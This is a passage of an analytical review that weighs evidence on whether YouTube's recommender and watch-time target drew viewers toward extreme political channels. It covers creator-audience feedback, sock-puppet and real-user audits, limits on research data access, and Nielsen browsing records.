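According to Bloomberg's investigation in the Daily Herald, a YouTube employee told a staff meeting a few days after the 2016 presidential election that publishers like Breitbart News and Infowars dominated the site's most-watched election videos. The remark started a discussion but led to no immediate change in policy. YouTube would not comment on the meeting, but said extreme content generally does not perform well on the site.

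The employee and the company could both have been right, because Infowars could do very well among election videos in November 2016 while most of the extreme videos on most subjects had hardly any viewers. The list of most-watched videos is decent evidence that some alternative outlets had large audiences during the campaign. It doesn't show how those viewers found the videos, and both outlets had popular websites that could have sent people to YouTube.

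About a year later, an employee put together an experimental "alt-right" category, which had high engagement. That is hard to reconcile with the small numbers in Munger and Phillips's data. The category may have been much broader than their 35 channels, or "engagement" may have included comments. Munger and Phillips found that Alt-Lite and Alt-Right videos drew many comments relative to their views, even as those views declined.

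### How audiences change creators

In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Kevin Munger (2024) extends the argument about demand. He argues that viewers influence what channels produce, because creators can see the views, likes and comments on every video and adapt to them. He thinks radicalization is best understood as a loop in which audiences and creators influence each other, whereas the usual account describes only how a channel or a recommender changes its viewers.

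If Munger is right, independent hosts should respond more strongly than those who also have a larger media company to please. To examine this, he classified a large sample of political channels as independent or affiliated, using more than fifteen years of data. He reports significant differences between the two groups on various audience measures. However, he deliberately describes patterns instead of testing for causes, and people who choose to go independent may already differ from network presenters.

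Lewis describes one creator who seems to fit the theory, the conservative vlogger Blaire White. In her first video, in December 2015, White conceded that some situations may give men privileges. The next month, she told a viewer who wanted her to make a video with Benjamin that many others had asked too. Her next upload, a week later, was called "Feminism Is Pointless". She later adopted slang from message boards known for bigotry, and made one video because viewers kept asking for it. This is only one case, and White may have been moving in that direction anyway.

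Payments from viewers can strengthen the effect. Stocking and colleagues found that 71 percent of popular independent news channels raised money through their pages, compared with 14 percent of news organisations' channels. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from Patreon, a site where fans pledge regular donations. In YouTube's Super Chat, introduced in 2017, viewers pay to have a comment highlighted during a livestream, and Lewis cites a count showing that two far-right broadcasts raised about $4,000 each. Hosts who depend on this income have a reason to please a few devoted fans, whatever YouTube's ranking favours. Super Chat came too late to explain the growth before 2017, but it could explain why some hosts kept making hours-long livestreams after their views fell.

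The loop also makes the recommender's role harder to see, because a host who sees a harsh video do well can't tell whether viewers wanted it or YouTube recommended it widely. The reward for harshness seems to have been modest on average. In Pew's sample, videos that were mostly negative about their subject averaged 184,000 views, 7 percent more than mixed or neutral ones. Positive videos averaged only 117,000.

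### Whether the target made the difference

None of these studies separates the effects of the billion-hour target, or of watch-time ranking in general, from those of cheap production and existing demand. Munger and Phillips come closest because they follow the same channels for years, but their chart of views begins ten months after YouTube changed its ranking, so it has no earlier data for comparison. A convincing test would compare long and short political videos before and after March 2012.

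Without such a test, premise 3 is plausible but only partly established. Right-wing alternative channels did grow while YouTube was pursuing its target, and the 2012 change probably helped long videos like theirs. But they would probably also have grown if YouTube had ranked videos by views, because they were cheap to run and had little competition. The evidence for left-wing alternative channels is thinner. International Policy Digest found that the left had more views than the right in 2018, although the right had more channels. It attributes the left's lead to television hosts such as John Oliver and Trevor Noah, who are part of established media.

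### The audience in 2026

In August 2026, 34 percent of American adults said they regularly got news on YouTube, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). The figure was 23 percent in 2020 and 35 percent in 2025, so growth seems to have stopped for now. Men are more likely than women to get news there (41 percent compared with 28 percent), while Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to do so (35 and 36 percent).

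These figures include people who watch clips from CNN. In the January 2020 survey by Stocking and colleagues, 26 percent of adults got news on YouTube, and 23 percent of those often got it from independent channels. That comes to about 6 percent of all adults. Among YouTube news viewers under 30, the share who often used independent channels was higher, at 31 percent. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025), which covers social media as a whole, reports that 21 percent of adults said they regularly got news from individuals with large followings, the same as a year earlier.

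In the 2020 survey, only 11 percent of YouTube's news viewers said they regularly watched the news videos the site recommended, though another 67 percent said they did so occasionally. People may not notice or remember which videos were recommended, so these answers are a rough guide at best. Nearly a third said they mostly let news videos play in the background, which still counts as watch time.

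Much of today's political talk happens on podcasts. YouTube says its users consume more than 100 million hours of podcasts a day, a tenth of the old target for the entire site. Roth reports in *YouTube now has a podcast chart, and Joe Rogan is on top* that YouTube's weekly chart ranks American podcasts by watch time. Rogan's was also the top podcast of 2025 on Spotify and Apple Podcasts, according to Pew Research Center, so he is now popular beyond YouTube. His years on YouTube may have helped him build that audience.

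The Shorenstein Center's *Tracking the Top Narratives on YouTube*, published in November 2026, gives the best picture of what these shows talk about. Julia Angwin, Anna Gibson and Rina Palta collected transcripts from shows on the weekly top 100 between late February and June. The transcripts cover nearly 9,000 hours from 157 podcasts, or about 57 hours per show. They used a language model to split the transcripts into segments and label each one by topic.

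Politics and current events took up 39.5 percent of the running time. This figure measures how much the shows published, regardless of how many people watched. Creators had filed more than a fifth of the political material under categories other than "News & Politics". Conservative commentators tended to label their episodes entertainment, while leading progressive ones tended to label theirs news. Munger and Phillips had found a similar pattern years earlier, when only 47 percent of their right-wing channels' videos carried the "News and Politics" label, compared with 82 percent of the mainstream outlets'. A study that relies on YouTube's categories will therefore tend to undercount right-wing political videos.

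Labelling whole shows as left or right can also mislead. The largest political topic was conflict in the Middle East, and most of what both left- and right-leaning podcasts said about the Iran war was negative. Hostile talk about vaccines was a small part of the total and came largely from a handful of podcasts hosted by comedians. A researcher who searched only news channels would probably have missed much of it.

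## Audits of where recommendations lead

Premise 4 is that recommendations led viewers from alternative news channels to extreme ones. Lewis showed which hosts appeared together, but not what YouTube suggested to the people watching them. Researchers study those suggestions through audits, in which a person or a program visits YouTube and records the recommendations. Since 2019, audits have mostly found that YouTube recommends more of whatever a viewer already watches and only occasionally recommends an extreme channel. Their results differ on how often it recommends extreme channels and whether its recommendations lean left or right. Hardly any audits cover the years of the billion-hour target.

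### How an audit works

Researchers begin an audit by listing political channels and deciding which are extreme, usually after watching some of the videos. Two of the best-known audits are *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) and *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019). The table shows how these two teams classified three hosts, alongside the categories of Munger and Phillips.

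| Host | Munger and Phillips | Ribeiro and colleagues | Ledwich and Zaitsev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Shapiro (The Daily Wire) | Conservative | Intellectual Dark Web | Religious Conservative |
| Steven Crowder | Conservative | Alt-lite | Provocateur |
| Stefan Molyneux | Alt-Lite | Alt-lite | White Identitarian |

The Intellectual Dark Web is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "White Identitarian" channels promote white superiority. Ledwich and Zaitsev would count a suggestion to watch Molyneux after Shapiro as a recommendation to a white supremacist. Ribeiro and colleagues would count it as a recommendation to the Alt-lite, which they treat as a possible gateway to extreme channels but not as extreme itself.

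The researchers then choose what kind of viewer to imitate. A browser with no cookies receives the recommendations YouTube gives a newcomer. To imitate a regular viewer of political talk, a sock puppet must first watch a series of such videos. Researchers can also recruit real people and record what YouTube shows them, which is more realistic but costs more. Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, tested how such choices, including whether to log in, affect recommendations, so that auditors could save money without losing accuracy.

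An audit that follows a path also needs a rule for clicking, and the rule can affect the result more than the recommendations do. Suppose that 1 in 200 recommendations beside political videos points to an extreme channel, and that each page shows ten recommendations. A program that clicks at random has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching an extreme channel if it stops after five clicks ($1 - 0.995^5$) and a 9.5 percent chance if it stops after twenty. At the same rate of recommendation, a viewer who wants extreme videos and clicks the first one to appear on any of twenty pages has a 63 percent chance ($1 - 0.995^{200}$), while a viewer who dislikes them and never clicks them has no chance.

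Finally, the result needs a baseline. If 5 percent of recommendations lead to extreme channels, that figure can be compared with those channels' share of all political videos or with the share a newcomer would get. Neither comparison measures amplification, which depends on what the same people would have watched otherwise. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) comes closer by using bots that first copy a real person's viewing, but most audits don't attempt this. An audit can therefore test premise 4 without settling premise 5, which is about cause.

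### Crawls before the 2016 election

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations before leaving Google in 2013, carried out the best-known audit from the years when YouTube was pursuing the target. His program, which had no viewing history, searched for a word, opened the top results, and followed the Up Next suggestions through several layers. In the three months before the 2016 presidential election, he ran it with equal numbers of searches for "Trump" and "Clinton" and collected about 8,000 videos.

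In February 2018, the Guardian published an analysis of the videos that the program had found. Of the 1,000 it had found most often, 643 clearly favoured one candidate: 551 favoured Trump and 92 favoured Clinton. Many made false claims about Clinton, such as that she had Parkinson's disease. YouTube responded that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, what they chose to watch and which videos were available.

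YouTube's answer is reasonable, but it explains the tilt without denying it. Chaslot did not measure how many pro-Trump videos were available to recommend, and an employee had noticed that Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos, so a recommender that favoured popular videos would have produced a similar list. Someone who searched for Clinton and let the suggested videos play would still probably have come across a lot of hostile material about her, some of it invented.

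Chaslot's crawls are weaker evidence for premise 4 because the program started from searches rather than talk shows, and a video that favours Trump is not necessarily extreme. A team led by Derek O'Callaghan had come closer in a 2015 paper on the far right. It reported that someone who opened an extreme right video was likely to be recommended more of the same, but that viewer had already found the extreme right. Chaslot later co-wrote *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), which tracks one kind of borderline content over time.

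### Commenters who moved, and simulated walks

Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments on some 331,000 videos from 349 channels and followed the commenters from year to year. About half of the people who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on Alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web channels. A substantial share of Alt-right commenters had earlier commented only on these milder channels. Commenters on ordinary media channels, the comparison group, were much less likely to start commenting on Alt-right channels.

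These figures describe the earlier commenting of people who had already reached the Alt-right. Suppose 1,000 people comment on Alt-right channels and 500 of them, or 50 percent, used to comment only on milder ones. If the milder channels had 100,000 commenters in all, 0.5 percent of those commenters moved. Both percentages are correct, but the second is the relevant one for anyone worried about what happens to a typical fan of Joe Rogan.

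Ledwich and Zaitsev object that commenters are a tiny and unusual part of the audience. Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments, and some people comment to provoke. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that comments are a good enough proxy because extreme videos attract so many, close to one for every five views on Alt-right channels in 2018. This only partly answers the objection, since a few devoted fans could have written most of those comments.

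The comments are valuable because they go back to the years of the watch-time target, when nobody was recording recommendations on this scale. But they don't show how anyone found a channel. A person who discovered Richard Spencer through Up Next leaves the same record as one who searched for his name after hearing him debate Carl Benjamin.

For the second part of the study, the team collected more than 2 million recommendations shown beside videos and about 10,000 from YouTube's automatically generated lists of related channels between May and July 2019, all without a viewing history. The researchers linked channels wherever YouTube recommended one from another and simulated viewers moving along the links. The simulated viewers easily got from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite, but they reached the Alt-right only through the lists of related channels.

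That makes the walks fairly weak support for premise 4. Viewers see Up Next beside every video, but they would have had to look through a list of related channels. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the recommender "enables Alt-right channels to be discovered". Their data support this but don't show whether many people discovered the channels this way.

### Recommendations to an anonymous viewer

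Mark Ledwich, a programmer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, came to nearly the opposite conclusion a few months later. They chose 816 political channels, almost all with more than 10,000 subscribers. They and a volunteer each watched more than 60 hours of video before labelling the channels. A program then collected the recommendations beside the channels' videos every day, again without a viewing history.

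YouTube does not publish how often people see each recommendation, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated it. If a fraction $f$ of the recommendations recorded beside video A point to video B, and A has $v$ views, then

$$\text{impressions from A to B} = f \times v \times 10,$$

because they counted ten recommendations per view. If 5 percent of the recommendations beside a video with 100,000 views point to a certain rival, the rival gets an estimated 50,000 impressions.

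Overall, recommendations flowed from small channels to large ones. Of the recommendations beside videos from centrist and left-leaning mainstream media, 51 percent led to channels in the same category, 18 percent to partisan left channels and 11 percent to partisan right ones. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations that other channels sent to the partisan right. White Identitarian and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations, and those beside their videos led mostly to Fox News and other big outlets. Independent channels on the left were also at a disadvantage. This is also evidence against premise 3 for alternative news as a whole, at least in 2019, because YouTube was sending the audience of independent commentators to established media.

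Ledwich and Zaitsev's data can't establish their claim that the recommender "actively discourages" visits to extremist content. They say they disproved the idea that YouTube exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, but they had no information about what anyone would otherwise seek out. A small percentage can also be a large number of recommendations. The mainstream category had 22 million views a day, so if one in a thousand of its recommendations had pointed to white supremacists, they would have received 220,000 impressions daily.

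The usual criticism is that hardly anyone resembles the anonymous viewer. Sancho McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, rewrote the paper's abstract so that its conclusions applied only to new YouTube users with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev accept that anonymity is their main limitation, but thought it would be odd for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for logged-in viewers. The same criteria can still produce different recommendations, however. The candidate network of 2016 calculated its recommendations from a viewer's last 50 videos, so it could send a newcomer to Fox News and a regular viewer of Molyneux to more of Molyneux's videos.

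The two researchers later tested this with Anton Laukemper in *Radical Bubbles on YouTube?* (2022), using bots whose watch histories matched various political tastes. Most of the bots received moderately more recommendations from their own category, especially on the home page, though the effect was weak for those that watched conspiracy or QAnon channels. Every political bot except the one that watched mainstream media received fewer mainstream videos than an anonymous viewer did. The 2019 study had therefore exaggerated how strongly YouTube pulled political viewers towards established media. Its finding that YouTube seldom recommended conspiracy channels held up better.

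### Audits with a viewing history

An earlier experiment also found that an account's history affects its recommendations. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compares YouTube with Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Only YouTube promoted extreme material to accounts that had interacted with far-right content. These accounts had shown an interest in the far right before the test, so the result concerns what YouTube recommends to people who already have that interest.

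Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, ran a much larger test with 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, from left to right. The researchers recorded the puppet's home page, then had it follow the Up Next suggestions from a fixed starting video, as autoplay would. They did not log the puppets in, because they couldn't create that many accounts and YouTube can personalise recommendations through cookies.

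To score a video's politics, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed $C$ well-known conservatives and $L$ well-known liberals in total, the video's slant was

$$\frac{C - L}{C + L}.$$

If 80 conservatives and 20 liberals share a video, its slant is 0.6, the point at which it counts as "right". This method can be applied to millions of videos, but it measures a video's audience rather than its content. A Fox News interview and a white nationalist's lecture could both score close to 1 if only conservatives shared them.

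In the 2022 version of the paper, Haroon and colleagues reported that YouTube directed users, particularly right-leaning ones, to "increasingly radical content". The version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023 is more cautious. The researchers still found that YouTube recommended videos that matched a puppet's politics, and for right-leaning puppets the match grew closer further along the trail, but they found no meaningful increase in how extreme the recommendations were. A growing proportion of recommendations did come from channels they called problematic, including Alt-right, QAnon and Intellectual Dark Web channels. Videos from these channels made up at most 2.5 percent of recommendations, but 36 percent of the puppets were recommended at least one.

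Those two figures are compatible. If each recommendation has a 2.5 percent chance of being problematic, someone who gets 18 of them has a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one. A newspaper could accurately report either that such recommendations are rare or that more than a third of users encounter them. The group is also very broad for judging premise 4, since a recommendation for Rogan would count.

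Automated accounts that watch only 30-second pieces of partisan video don't behave much like people. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Megan Brown, James Bisbee and colleagues therefore recruited 527 real users in the autumn of 2020. The participants logged in to their own accounts and installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each started from an assigned video and clicked through 20 sets of recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always taking the second one.

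By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting slightly different recommendations, and the range of political views in them had narrowed. Few participants ended up in anything like a rabbit hole. On average, the recommendations moved everyone, including liberals, somewhat to the right, though only to moderately conservative material.

In an interview with Angwin for The Markup, Brown explained that her team set the threshold for a rabbit hole at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ideological distribution. This is a sensible way to detect movement towards the edges, but it always counts the outermost tenth of the distribution as extreme, whether the videos there in a given year are Shapiro's or David Duke's.

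In *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Is Left-Leaning in the United States* (August 2023), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues found that YouTube drew viewers away from both political extremes, but more strongly from the far right. They created six kinds of artificial viewer, from far left to far right, which together watched more than eight months of video and were recommended over 120,000 different videos. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, cite the study's finding that recommendations leaned left even for viewers with no watch history.

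### Why the answers differ

Brown found a moderate pull to the right and Ibrahim found a pull to the left, but these results may conflict less than they seem to. The two teams scored ideology differently, so their scales may not have had the same midpoint. If one team puts CNN at zero and the other puts it well to the left, the same CNN clips will count as neutral in the first study and left-leaning in the second. The viewers also differed, since Brown's participants had years of personal viewing history. Both teams found that few recommendations led to the extremes, which matters more for premise 4.

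| Audit | When | Viewing history | How the path continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaslot | Before the 2016 election | None | Up Next, several layers deep |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | May to July 2019 | None | Simulated walks on a map of recommendations |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | 2019 | None | No path; estimated impressions |
| Brown and colleagues | Autumn 2020 | Real accounts | Fixed rule, 20 clicks |
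| Haroon and colleagues | By early 2022 | 100 partisan videos | Up Next, as autoplay would |

Differences in how researchers label channels probably explain as much of the disagreement as anything in the table. According to Haroon and colleagues, the 2019 walks showed that about 5 percent of paths led from moderate to extreme channels. They give a figure of 16 percent for the study by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who had concluded that YouTube steered people away from extremists. Presumably Haroon's team counted some partisan channels as extreme. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on whether a recommendation for a strongly partisan show counts as a step towards extremism.

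The effect of personalisation is clearer. Audits that use no watch history find that recommendations tend to lead towards big mainstream channels, and adding a watch history weakens this tendency. Neither kind of audit has found that Up Next routinely leads viewers of ordinary political talk to white nationalists.

The dates of the later audits limit what they can show about the original accusation. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, and every audit in the table except Chaslot's came after that. Some commentators took Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper as a refutation of Tufekci, but she had described what she saw in 2016 and 2017. YouTube may have recommended extreme channels far more often then, or about as rarely as it did later, with a few startling cases getting all the attention. Premise 4 is still largely untested for the years of the billion-hour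 target, and researchers can no longer record the recommendations from those years.

### Three audits from 2026

YouTube may personalise recommendations even for a sock puppet with no YouTube history. Google's tracking software runs on a large share of news sites, and the company's privacy policy allows it to use the data it collects there to personalise YouTube. Chouaki and colleagues tested whether it does so, using 100 sock puppets. Each watched one sports video, so that YouTube would start making recommendations, and then visited 20 news articles a day for five days. Some used Chrome, which let Google track them, and others used Brave, which blocks trackers.

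The team compared the titles and transcripts of the recommended videos with claims that the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had rated false. In Chrome, but not in Brave, the videos became slightly more similar to the false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale whose maximum is 1. The paper gives no date for the test, but the fact-checks run to October 2025, so the recommendations are probably recent.

The results are preliminary, and the change is tiny. Similarity is also a flawed measure of misinformation, because a video that debunks a claim uses much the same words as one that spreads it. The researchers have not yet analysed whether reading left-wing or right-wing sites changes the politics of the recommendations. If it does, earlier audits will have missed part of what happens when a person reads Breitbart and later opens YouTube.

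Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues collected the data for *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) between January 17 and April 10, 2022, during the French presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, a bot with no history opened YouTube's national news section, watched a random video for about five minutes, and let autoplay choose four more. The bots recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

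In France, autoplay moved viewers from established media towards YouTube's own creators. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations for television channels fell from about 96,000 to 74,000 and those for newspapers from 24,000 to 8,000, while recommendations for YouTubers and politicians with their own channels rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Television still received more recommendations than that last group, but the shift was the reverse of what Ledwich and Zaitsev found in the United States.

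Almost all the recommendations for politicians' channels went to the far left, chiefly Jean-Luc Mélenchon, or to the far right. The exact numbers are doubtful because the paper's text gives 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, while its statistical models, which cover all 1.31 million recommendations, include only about 88,000 and 15,000. By either count, the moderate left, centre and moderate right together received fewer than 1,500.

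Figeac and colleagues call this a structural bias in the recommender, but acknowledge that they can't tell how far it reflects the supply of videos. This uncertainty weakens their claim considerably. Mélenchon had built a large YouTube audience over years, and only two of the 1,000 most recommended sources were channels belonging to centrist politicians. Selecting politicians' videos at random might have produced a similar imbalance. The "extreme" category also includes Mélenchon, a leading candidate who won 22 percent of the vote that April.

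The far left and far right already dominated the bots' recommendations at the first step, and their share grew only slightly afterwards. The bots were therefore not led gradually from milder videos to more extreme ones. Someone who opened the news section, for example, saw Mélenchon immediately.

Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, studied language instead of politics. Parents in Kyrgyzstan had told the team that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers took popular search terms from May 2023, though the paper doesn't date the audit. They had sock puppets watch ten videos for children or adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian, and then browse for eight steps. Students in Bishkek labelled the language of 10,741 videos by hand.

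Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos or Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting videos in the same language. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mostly Kyrgyz suggestions at first, but by the eighth step they were getting more videos in English, or with no words, than in Kyrgyz. A shortage of Kyrgyz children's videos can't fully explain this, since two channels alone had more than 1,300 hours of them. When a puppet imitated a Kyrgyz-speaking parent who watched first and then handed the device to a child, the recommendations stayed mostly Kyrgyz.

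Here recommendations steadily led viewers away from what they had chosen, as critics fear they do in politics. But they led towards more popular material, rather than the less popular material at the end of a rabbit hole. Ledwich and Zaitsev saw a similar drift from small political channels to large ones. A recommender that learns from what similar viewers watched next has more evidence about popular videos, so it may usually drift towards them when a viewer's history provides little information.

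### What researchers can still collect

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that audits of YouTube multiplied partly because the company made them easy. Researchers could submit a video to YouTube's API, an interface through which programs request data, and get back a list of related videos. Google announced on June 12, 2023, that it would withdraw this feature and did so on August 7.

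The feature only approximated what viewers saw and ignored their history, so the best audits were already using sock puppets and browser extensions instead. But it was cheap, and it gave different teams the same kind of data. Without it, an auditor has to run real browsers or copy information from YouTube's web pages, which can make the legality of the work unclear. A graduate student could once have repeated the 2019 walks every month, but that is now much harder.

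Searching through YouTube's API still works, but unreliably. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran eleven searches every week for six months from April 2024, each time requesting videos published since October 2023. For busy topics such as the war in Ukraine, they got about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for any earlier day, even though the older videos were still on YouTube.

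The videos a study finds can depend on when researchers run the search. On June 10, 2024, the day after the European Parliament election, a search for the election returned 8,354 videos from the preceding month. Ten weeks later, the same search returned 635, including only five of the ten most viewed videos from the first batch. Only about a quarter of the videos in the first batch mentioned the European election in their title, description or tags, and some were about the general election in India.

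In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) repeated the same searches about past events, including Brexit and the Capitol riot, every five days from February to April 2025. In the worst cases, the first and last sets of results had only 46 percent of their videos in common. Deleted videos can't explain this, because later searches also returned old videos that earlier ones had missed. Searches on narrower topics were more consistent, and requests for a particular video or channel worked properly.

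For audits of political channels, the problem mainly affects the first step, finding the channels. A team that already has a list can still collect the channels' videos, but one that searches for extreme channels, as Ribeiro and colleagues partly did, might get a different list in March than in April and could mistake the difference for a change in YouTube's recommendations.

Since July 2022, YouTube has run a programme that gives approved researchers as many API requests as their project needs, compared with an ordinary limit of 100 searches a day. Extra requests don't help when a search leaves videos out, though. Records of which recommendations YouTube showed to whom, and which ones people clicked, would settle most of the arguments above, but the API has never included them.

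The European Union's Digital Services Act could in principle open those records. Article 40 requires very large platforms to let researchers use publicly accessible data. It also allows vetted researchers to request internal data through a national regulator if they are studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Rieder and colleagues argue that YouTube's search doesn't meet the law's requirements, since nobody can assess the risks of videos they can't find.

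Researchers also need to know what internal data exist before they can request them, so the rules require platforms to publish a catalogue. The *Google Youtube Data Catalogue*, a log kept by the German social science institute GESIS, tracks changes to the page it lists as YouTube's. In August 2026 that page was the "getting started" guide to the API. If YouTube offers nothing fuller, researchers who want recommendation records will have to guess what the company keeps. To succeed, a request would still have to concern risks in Europe, so it is unlikely to show what YouTube recommended to Americans in 2016.

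## What real viewers watched, and how much recommendations added

Premise 5 is that the recommender, rather than viewers' own choice, led viewers to extreme channels. Audits record what YouTube offers, but testing this causal claim requires records of what real people watched and a way to estimate what they would have watched without the recommender. Two research groups obtained viewing records and found that very few people did most of the extreme viewing, and that many of these viewers arrived through subscriptions or links from other websites. This is good evidence that the recommender was not the main cause in the years since 2019, but much weaker evidence about earlier years.

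### Compared with what?

Counting clicks on recommendations overstates their effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. If that person would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation didn't cause the visit to the hat's page. YouTube's claim that recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time relies on the same kind of count.

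For premise 5, the effect on person $i$ is

$$\text{effect}_i = Y_i(\text{actual}) - Y_i(\text{alternative}),$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of extreme material the person watches over some period. Researchers can observe the first term. They have to estimate the second, and to do that they must first decide what the alternative is. It could be a YouTube without recommendations, a YouTube with a neutral recommender, or whatever the person was choosing before.

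Suppose an imaginary viewer, Lee, watches 20 videos in May, of which 5 come from extreme channels.

| Compared with | Videos | Extreme videos | Extreme videos added | Change in extreme share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations in May | 8 | 4 | +1 | 50% to 25% |
| A neutral recommender in May | 20 | 2 | +3 | 10% to 25% |
| Lee's own viewing in April | 20 | 6 | −1 | 30% to 25% |

Without recommendations, Lee would have watched only the 8 videos that came from searches, subscriptions and links. A neutral recommender, meaning one that suggests popular videos to everybody, would have led Lee to 2 extreme videos. So YouTube's recommender added one extreme video, added three, or removed one, depending on the baseline. Even with a single baseline, the answer can depend on whether we count extreme videos or measure their share of viewing. Compared with no recommendations, YouTube added one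 extreme video but halved the extreme share of Lee's viewing, because it also added eleven other videos. The count is probably the better measure for anyone worried about what Lee might come to believe, but some of the best studies measure the share.

None of the baselines is ideal. Without recommendations, people might search more or leave for another site. A neutral recommender may not exist. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared how often several recommenders suggested items with content warnings, such as one for gore, with how often such items appeared in each user's history. Recommending the most popular items amplified this material most in one dataset, and recommending random items amplified it most in the other. The personalized recommenders amplified it least. A researcher who used random suggestions as the neutral baseline could therefore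 credit YouTube with protecting viewers from material that only the baseline would have shown them. Using a viewer's past choices as the baseline avoids this problem, but earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices.

Testing the story about the billion-hour target would require another comparison, with a YouTube that had kept ranking videos by views. Nobody outside the company has been able to estimate what people would have watched on that version.

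### Browsing records from 2016 to 2019

The largest study of real viewing is *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021). It used records from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which logs the web addresses that a representative panel of Americans visits on their computers. The data cover 309,813 people and more than 21 million video views from January 2016 to December 2019, a period that includes most of the last year of the billion-hour target.

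The team took its channel labels from two 2019 audits, one by Ribeiro's group and one by Ledwich and Zaitsev, and merged them into six categories. Five run from far left to far right. The sixth, "anti-woke", consists mainly of the Intellectual Dark Web and channels that oppose social justice movements, and it overlaps heavily with what other researchers call alternative. A fifth of the videos were no longer available, including everything from Infowars, which YouTube had removed. The researchers trained software to predict the categories of these videos from what people watched and read around the same time. They kept only high-confidence predictions, so their totals are probably too low.

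Political videos were a small part of what people watched on YouTube. News of every kind accounted for about 11 percent of viewing time, and the 974 labelled channels accounted for 3.3 percent. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel and 764,000 from an anti-woke one.

The group of people who mainly watched far-right channels was about 0.05 percent of users and shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But its members watched more, and far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. This rise is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in Alt-Lite and Alt-Right views that Munger and Phillips found from 2017. However, the two teams used different lists of channels, and fewer people watching for longer would reduce views more than viewing time.

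Anti-woke channels gained viewers and watch time. Their share of viewing more than tripled, from 0.31 to 1.02 percent, while the share for news as a whole rose from 8 to 11 percent. This means they grew much faster than YouTube did. Premise 3 lacked this kind of evidence for the years up to 2016. But most of this growth came after YouTube had reached its target, and the records don't show whether the ranking caused it.

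From one month to the next, about 2 percent of the anti-woke group became mainly far-right viewers, compared with 4 percent of the ordinary right-wing group and 1 percent of the centrist group. Six percent of the far-right group moved the other way, to the anti-woke group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the idea of anti-woke channels as a gateway to the far right lacks support. That seems right for the typical viewer, but the groups differ in size. If the anti-woke group were three times as large as the far-right group, the same number of people would move in each direction.

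### How people reached far-right videos

To find out how people arrived at a video, the team looked at the page each person had visited just before it. The table gives the results as percentages of views.

| Page visited just before | Left | Centre | Anti-woke | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40 | 32 | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| YouTube home page | 11 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
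| Search | 10 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| A channel's own page | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Another website | 34 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere as from a previous video. That comparison wrongly groups the home page with the other sources, since much of the home page consists of recommendations. Together, the home page and previous videos led to about 44 percent of views for the far right, 51 percent for the left and 41 percent for the centre. Recommendations could therefore have led to close to half of far-right views, though some of those clicks must have been on subscribed channels or on links in a video's description. The figure could also be too low, because the method can count a recommended video playing in a background tab as one reached from another website.

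Far-right videos did not depend on recommendations more than other political videos did, as they should have if YouTube had been pushing them in particular. The anti-woke channels tied with the left for the highest figure, at 51 percent, so recommendations may have mattered a good deal for them.

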